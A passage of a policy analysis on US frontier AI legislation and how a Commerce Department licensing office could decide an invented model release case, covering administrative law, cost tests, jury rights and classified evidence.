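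Democrats then won both chambers, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress takes office in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

It may return in a different form. Trahan's revision of November 19 lacked Obernolte's support, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might advance it without him. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors largely without people. None of these reported changes concerns the test for an emergency order.

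The revision would also change which state laws the bill displaces. The July text bars states from adopting or enforcing any law, regulation or order that puts new substantive obligations on developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's version would displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters, quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, was among the supporters of the July text's approach who wanted uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patch" of rules.

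Divided government limits what the new Democratic majority can do. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 Senate votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the accord he and six technology executives signed in September relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His Executive Order 14409 also rules out requiring a license before a model's release, although Congress could require one by statute.

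The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds bipartisan support for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk framework, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Duties to publish and report seem easiest to pass because they avoid the hardest disagreement. Giving the Commerce Department a new power to stop models would require Democrats to trust an administration they have promised to investigate, and the president to sign a limit on his own freedom to act under other statutes. Requiring the government to go to a judge first might ease the Democrats' worry, but not the president's.

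## How a frontier AI license case would run

No American agency has ever licensed an AI model, so any account of a license case involves some guesswork. Suppose Congress passes a short statute that prohibits releasing a frontier model without a license from a new office in the Commerce Department. The office must grant the license if it finds the release "consistent with public safety", and it may attach "reasonable conditions". It may act by rule or by order, and the Administrative Procedure Act applies. The statute leaves the office to define a frontier model and does not specify which tests count or how much a condition may cost.

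### Why the office needs a statute

Without such a statute, the office would face the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 program under which coal plants would have had to produce less electricity or subsidize cleaner sources. The EPA had based the program on a general phrase in the Clean Air Act, "best system of emission reduction".

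Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that licensing AI models would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They find that no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier models in general. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, similarly think that a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation, although existing powers might achieve some of its goals.

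President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies toward national defense. Mark and Scher doubt that the Act could support licensing, because Congress wrote it to secure scarce materials, whereas model weights can be copied. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it.

Acting against one company at a time would probably not let an agency avoid the doctrine for long. An order about one model has a much smaller economic effect than a national rule, but a legal theory that lets an agency stop one release for safety reasons would let it stop all of them, and a court would notice. The June export letter had a somewhat stronger legal basis because Congress had plainly authorized export controls. Justice Kavanaugh also suggested in a 2025 concurrence that the doctrine does not apply to national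 security and foreign policy. The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the administration's control over model releases "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", imposed without explicit authority from Congress.

### What to settle for everyone

Once Congress has required a license, the office has to decide which questions to answer in advance for all developers.

| Question | Rule or order | Reason |
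|---|---|---|
| Which models need a license | Rule | Developers need to know before they start training |
| What an application contains | Rule | Applicants can prepare, and the office can compare them |
| Deadlines, outside parties and confidential evidence | Rule | Officials cannot adjust the procedure to favor or hurt one company |
| How much to spend on an unproven risk | Rule | This is a policy choice that further tests will not settle |
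| Which tests to run | Rule for a minimum, order for the rest | Test methods change quickly |
| What the tests show about a model | Order | The facts concern one product |
| Which conditions to attach | Order | The answer depends on the product's safeguards, customers and costs |

The main reason for leaving so much to orders is that rulemaking is slow. Mark and Scher describe the timeline for an important federal regulation. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, can spend 90 days on the proposal. Public comment usually lasts another 30 to 60 days, and review of the final text can take 90 more. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. An office that wrote every test into a regulation would often judge new models by tests chosen for the previous generation.

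Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure. But individual orders don't go through public comment or White House review of regulations, so an office that decided fast-changing questions through orders would need fewer exemptions.

It would still have to issue its first rule quickly. Mark and Scher suggest the good-cause exception and cite *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), in which the D.C. Circuit let aviation agencies skip public comment on rules for revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk. The agencies issued those rules in 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But courts read the exception narrowly, and an office that had known about AI risks for years would have trouble arguing that they took it by surprise. Congress could help by setting a short deadline for an interim rule.

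The Paperwork Reduction Act can also cause delay, because it requires the White House budget office to approve any set of identical questions that an agency puts to ten or more persons. The steps Mark and Scher list take 208 days, and the budget office's own 60-day review follows. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but regulations under the Act presume at least ten respondents when a rule puts questions to a whole industry. The standard application form would therefore need approval, but questions about one model's unusual test results would not.

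### An invented application

This case is entirely invented. Tolland Systems asks to release Heron, a general-purpose model that cost $1.2 billion to develop. Tolland expects it to bring in $2 billion in its first year. The dispute is over whether Heron would help people with no scientific training make a biological weapon. In two studies, researchers asked volunteers to plan a harmless task of similar difficulty, with half using Heron and half using only the internet.

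| Study | Succeeded with Heron | Succeeded with the internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolland's | 9 of 60 (15%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 2 points |
| The office's | 14 of 40 (35%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 20 points |
| Both together | 23 of 100 (23%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 9 points |

If Heron made no difference, chance would produce a combined gap this large about one time in ten. But combining the studies is misleading, because they tested different things. Tolland's volunteers had one day with the version it plans to sell, which has a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. The office's volunteers had two weeks and no filter. The office's study measures how much help the model can give without the filter, while Tolland's measures how much an ordinary user can get from the product. Neither shows what a patient user could extract by working around the filter.

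The office's staff propose two conditions. The first would require Tolland to monitor biology conversations for signs of weapons work and report its findings every quarter, which would cost $60 million, or 3 percent of expected first-year revenue. The second would require Tolland to withhold Heron's advanced biology functions from all customers. Drug companies and laboratories are among Tolland's best customers, so this would cost $800 million, or 40 percent of that revenue.

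The office can clearly require monitoring, an ordinary license condition. Tolland would argue that the second condition amounts to a partial refusal, and that a ban on a capability belongs in a general rule, as the e-cigarette makers argued about flavors. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would interpret "reasonable conditions" without deferring to the office. The judge would probably accept that the power to refuse the whole license includes the power to grant part of it. The dispute would then be about whether this condition is reasonable.

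The second condition also raises a free-speech problem. Mark and Scher think courts may treat a model's answers as protected speech, but would uphold a neutral licensing system that served an important public interest. A rule against answering questions on one subject looks less neutral, so a court might demand a stronger justification. Mark and Scher expect weapons to be an easier case than loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract. They compare it with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let the government ban support for terrorist groups without proving that an attack was imminent.

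As the applicant, Tolland must prove that the release is consistent with public safety. Suppose the hearing officer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Heron, sold with its filter, would give novices real help. Tolland wins if it only has to show that the product is more likely than not harmless, but under a stricter standard it would need a license condition that reduces that chance. The office can reasonably adopt a stricter standard, but it should do so in a rule, because the choice of standard affects the outcome more than either study does.

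It is less clear who bears the burden of proof for the conditions, and a careful office would assume that it does. To require monitoring, the office needs to show only that the studies conflict and that watching real conversations would supply information both lack. To justify withholding, it needs evidence that people will get dangerous help from the product Tolland plans to sell. The office's own study had the filter switched off, so it would probably fail to show this.

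### What each condition is worth

Monitoring also does better under a cost test, though the 3 percent figure makes its advantage look clearer than it is. California's benchmark for power lines is 4 percent of project cost. If the office applied that benchmark to Heron's development cost, Tolland's budget would be $48 million, but monitoring costs $60 million, or 5 percent. The office would therefore have to specify the base for its percentage.

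Tolland's lost revenue is a poor measure of the total loss. It includes money Tolland would have spent to earn it, and it leaves out customers' losses, such as slower drug research at a laboratory. Some of the revenue would also go to a competitor.

The office could instead compare the cost with the expected harm, as the Carnegie Mellon group did when it set a limit on spending per person. If the office valued preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the figure federal agencies use, an attack that killed 500 people would cost $5 billion. Monitoring would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an attack by 1.2 percentage points a year, while withholding would have to cut it by 16 points. Nobody has evidence for a 16-point effect, and even 1.2 points is a lot to expect from monitoring one model.

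If the attack killed 50,000 people, the figures would fall to 0.012 and 0.16 points, and either condition might be worth its cost. Under the sliding scale that Judge Wright described in *Ethyl*, an office could justify almost any condition by imagining a large enough disaster. That is a good reason to cap the cost of precautions that rest on conflicting evidence, and to require better evidence for more expensive ones.

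The office would also have to consider a middle course, which is to let Tolland sell the biology functions only to laboratories whose identity it had checked. If this recovered three quarters of the lost sales, the condition would cost $200 million a year. Applying it for six months, while a third study tested the filtered product on persistent users, would cost about $100 million. The office would still need more evidence for this than for monitoring, but it could defend a short restriction as a gradual start of the kind Judge Preston described in *Telstra*.

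### The reasons and the next applicant

The statement of reasons for monitoring can be short. In it, the office should say that the studies conflict because they tested different versions, that it does not find Heron dangerous, and that monitoring is a fairly cheap way to learn more. Under *Chenery I*, the office would have to defend the condition in court on those grounds. If it instead wrote that Heron helps novices build weapons, a court might strike down a sensible condition because the evidence did not support that claim.

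To withhold the biology functions, the office would also have to explain why a study done without the filter predicts what happens with it, why checking customers would not be enough, and why similar models already on sale keep the same functions. Asserting an "unacceptable risk", as in the June letter, would not explain any of this.

The next applicant, also invented, is a small developer called Pell. Much of the cost of monitoring is fixed, so Pell would pay $20 million, or 20 percent of its expected revenue of $100 million. If the office copied Tolland's condition into Pell's license because monitoring was cheap for Tolland, it would be relying on a reason that doesn't apply to Pell. Pell must be able to argue this, and the labor board's treatment of Wyman-Gordon shows what happens when officials treat an earlier order as settled. The office should therefore state in the first order which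 facts made monitoring reasonable, including its cost.

If the office attached the same condition to five or six licenses in a row, it should propose a rule, as the NRC and the EPA generally do. By then it would have monitoring reports to publish for comment. Tolland would want its license to expire or reopen at that point, so that it would not be held to an older, stricter condition than its competitors.

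### Fines, suspensions and juries

Suppose Tolland neglects the monitoring for 50 days, and the statute sets a penalty of $1 million a day. The office may not be able to collect the $50 million by its own order, because the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". The Supreme Court required a jury for the SEC's fraud penalties in *Jarkesy* (2024) because the penalties were meant to punish and the claim resembled an ordinary fraud suit.

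Two years later, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Court upheld a different arrangement by eight votes to one. The case concerned phone companies that had sold their customers' location data. Without a jury, the FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that these orders did not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets, and no interest builds up on an unpaid order. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years, and the jury decides the case as if the FCC had never found any facts. In *Jarkesy*, by contrast, the SEC could garnish wages once its own proceedings ended.

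Congress could apply the FCC's arrangement to AI licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an agency could still investigate and make preliminary findings if the company faced no penalty for not paying a fine and the agency could not use the order to pay against it in other matters. Companies may now refuse payment more often, and the Justice Department would decide which cases to take to court.

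The ban on using an unpaid order in other proceedings is awkward for a licensing office, which wants to consider an applicant's record. The Court left room for the FCC to consider the facts behind an unpaid order in a later proceeding, where the company can contest them again. When Tolland applied to release its next model, the office could bring evidence that Tolland had neglected the monitoring, but it could not rely on the fine itself.

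Suspending Heron's license would be faster, and a pending case suggests that it would not require a jury. The Labor Department had imposed more than $212,000 in penalties and nearly $370,000 in back wages on Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, over its treatment of 96 foreign workers (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*). The Third Circuit held that the farm was entitled to have its case heard in federal court, but added that the department could use its own proceedings "to bar Sun Valley from the program" (quoted in Klar, *Noncitizen Farm Workers and Visa Enforcement Collide at SCOTUS*). By that reasoning, the office could suspend a license through its own proceedings even if it needed a court to impose a fine.

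The government also argues that the agency can impose the fines without going to court, because disputes over conditions tied to a government privilege involve "public rights," which agencies may decide themselves. The Cato Institute's *Farm Owners Accused of Labor Violations* describes this argument and opposes it. Cato, which filed a brief for the farm, says the government would be forcing employers to surrender a constitutional right in order to join the program. If the Court accepted the government's argument, an AI office could probably try to fine licensees the same way, although a developer would reply that it is selling its own product, not asking for a government benefit.

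The justices seemed divided when they heard the case on November 10, according to KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). The Justice Department's lawyer said that moving all penalties into court would be "the nuclear option". Fritze expected a decision in mid-2027. A statute on the FCC model should survive whichever side wins.

Even a suspension could be challenged under *Jarkesy*. Gilbert Orbea, whose organization filed a brief supporting the FCC's position, complains in Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* that some lower courts have stretched the decision to cases without money penalties. One court vacated a Federal Trade Commission proceeding that had ended in an order telling a tax company to stop deceptive advertising.

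These limits could make the office harsher. If a fine takes years and a suspension takes a day, officials may suspend a license over a minor breach. To avoid this, the office could write smaller steps into the license. For example, Tolland might have to stop adding customers for the biology functions whenever a monitoring report was more than 30 days late.

### Evidence the applicant cannot see

Some evidence about weapons will be classified. The voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order relies on a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, according to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. In a compulsory system, a secret passing score would be hard to defend, because developers could not know what the office expected. The office could treat the benchmark like an exam, publishing the subject and the passing score but keeping the questions secret,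 which would also stop developers from training their models on them.

*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) is the best guide for evidence about a single company. A Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the president ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold classified evidence. In *Jifry*, the same court read the classified evidence about the pilots privately and upheld the loss of their certificates.

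A judge who reads the evidence alone may miss something the applicant would have noticed. In the invented case, the office could keep its list of test tasks secret, but Tolland would need to know that the filter was off, because its best argument depends on it. The procedural rule should therefore require the office to disclose how it ran each study, even when it cannot disclose the tasks.

Tolland would have a stronger right to this process if the statute required the office to license qualified applicants than if it only allowed the office to do so. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, since due process protects only interests that the law already recognizes.

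### The argument over licensing

Licensing frontier AI attracted prominent support in 2023. In a paper from that year, cited by Mark and Scher, Markus Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary standards would probably not be enough. They suggested that government might license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development, but said such a system would be difficult to balance well. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and RAND's head, Jason Matheny, both endorsed licensing before the Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses that depended on testing, risk management and incident reports. Salvador wanted to supply the detailed design he thought earlier work lacked.

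Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) were more doubtful. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing and found problems with all four. In their Stanford HAI policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, they say that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, which would take months or years to set up. Licensing might also burden smaller developers most, hinder useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies.

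The objection about time is weaker if the office can start with a short rule and develop the rest in individual cases. *Chenery II* allows this unless the statute requires standards first. But part of the problem remains. In Heron's application, two competent studies gave different answers, and the office had no agreed way to choose between them. The objection about smaller developers is stronger. For the same safeguard, Pell would pay a share of its revenue almost seven times as large as Tolland's, so the office would need lighter conditions for small firms or a shared monitoring service.

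Mark and Scher have the opposite worry, that administrative law will make licensing too slow to keep up with AI. Both criticisms depend on the assumption that the office will put most of its standards into general rules.

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that regulators should wait, because information about a new technology is valuable and they should not commit themselves before they have it. It also recommends expiry dates and periodic reviews for AI regulations. Waiting keeps the government's options open only if a release can be reversed. Tolland runs Heron on its own servers and could withdraw a function overnight, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for a release like Heron's than for published weights.

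### A handful of developers

Individual orders are more practical for the few companies that build frontier models than they would be for thousands of employers. Each company's safeguards, customers and test results differ, so the decisions rest on "individual grounds", in Justice Holmes's phrase from the Denver tax cases. The office could read every application closely, and developers could follow every published decision. A general rule for five companies might also amount to little more than five individual orders, with each company lobbying for the wording that suits it.

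But a small market also makes favoritism easier and more profitable. If the office withheld Heron's biology functions, a competitor allowed to keep its own could win the $800 million in sales that Heron lost. The R Street Institute applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI regulation. The theory holds that campaigners with a moral case for a rule give cover to companies that profit from it, as bootleggers profited from bans on selling alcohol. Altman's support for licensing fits this pattern, though it would also fit a sincere concern about safety.

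Officials may themselves want favors from applicants. The government buys AI models as well as regulating them, and it had already punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams calls for licenses with independent testing before deployment, but warns that licensing must not let an administration "extract favors, including unrestricted military access to AI models". With so few applicants, there may be no similar case for comparison, so a company that suspects unfair treatment will find it hard to prove.

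On balance, the small number of developers is a good reason to judge models individually, but only if the office commits in advance to how it will treat cost and proof, and publishes its orders. Judging by the June letters, officials would do neither unless required to. The office could also review competing models at the same time with the same tests, which would make unequal treatment visible. Officials would still choose whom to restrict, but they would have to explain their choices in front of the other applicants.

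The people at risk from a dangerous model far outnumber its developers, and they would not normally take part in the hearing. Residents along the Waiau line knew they lived near it and could ask to become parties. Nobody knows in advance who would be harmed by a weapon that a model helped to make, so the only parties to Heron's application might be Tolland and the office's staff. The office's procedural rule could let independent scientists and public-interest groups intervene. Their participation would not replace public comment on how much risk people should accept, a question that affects everyone and does not depend on Heron's test results.
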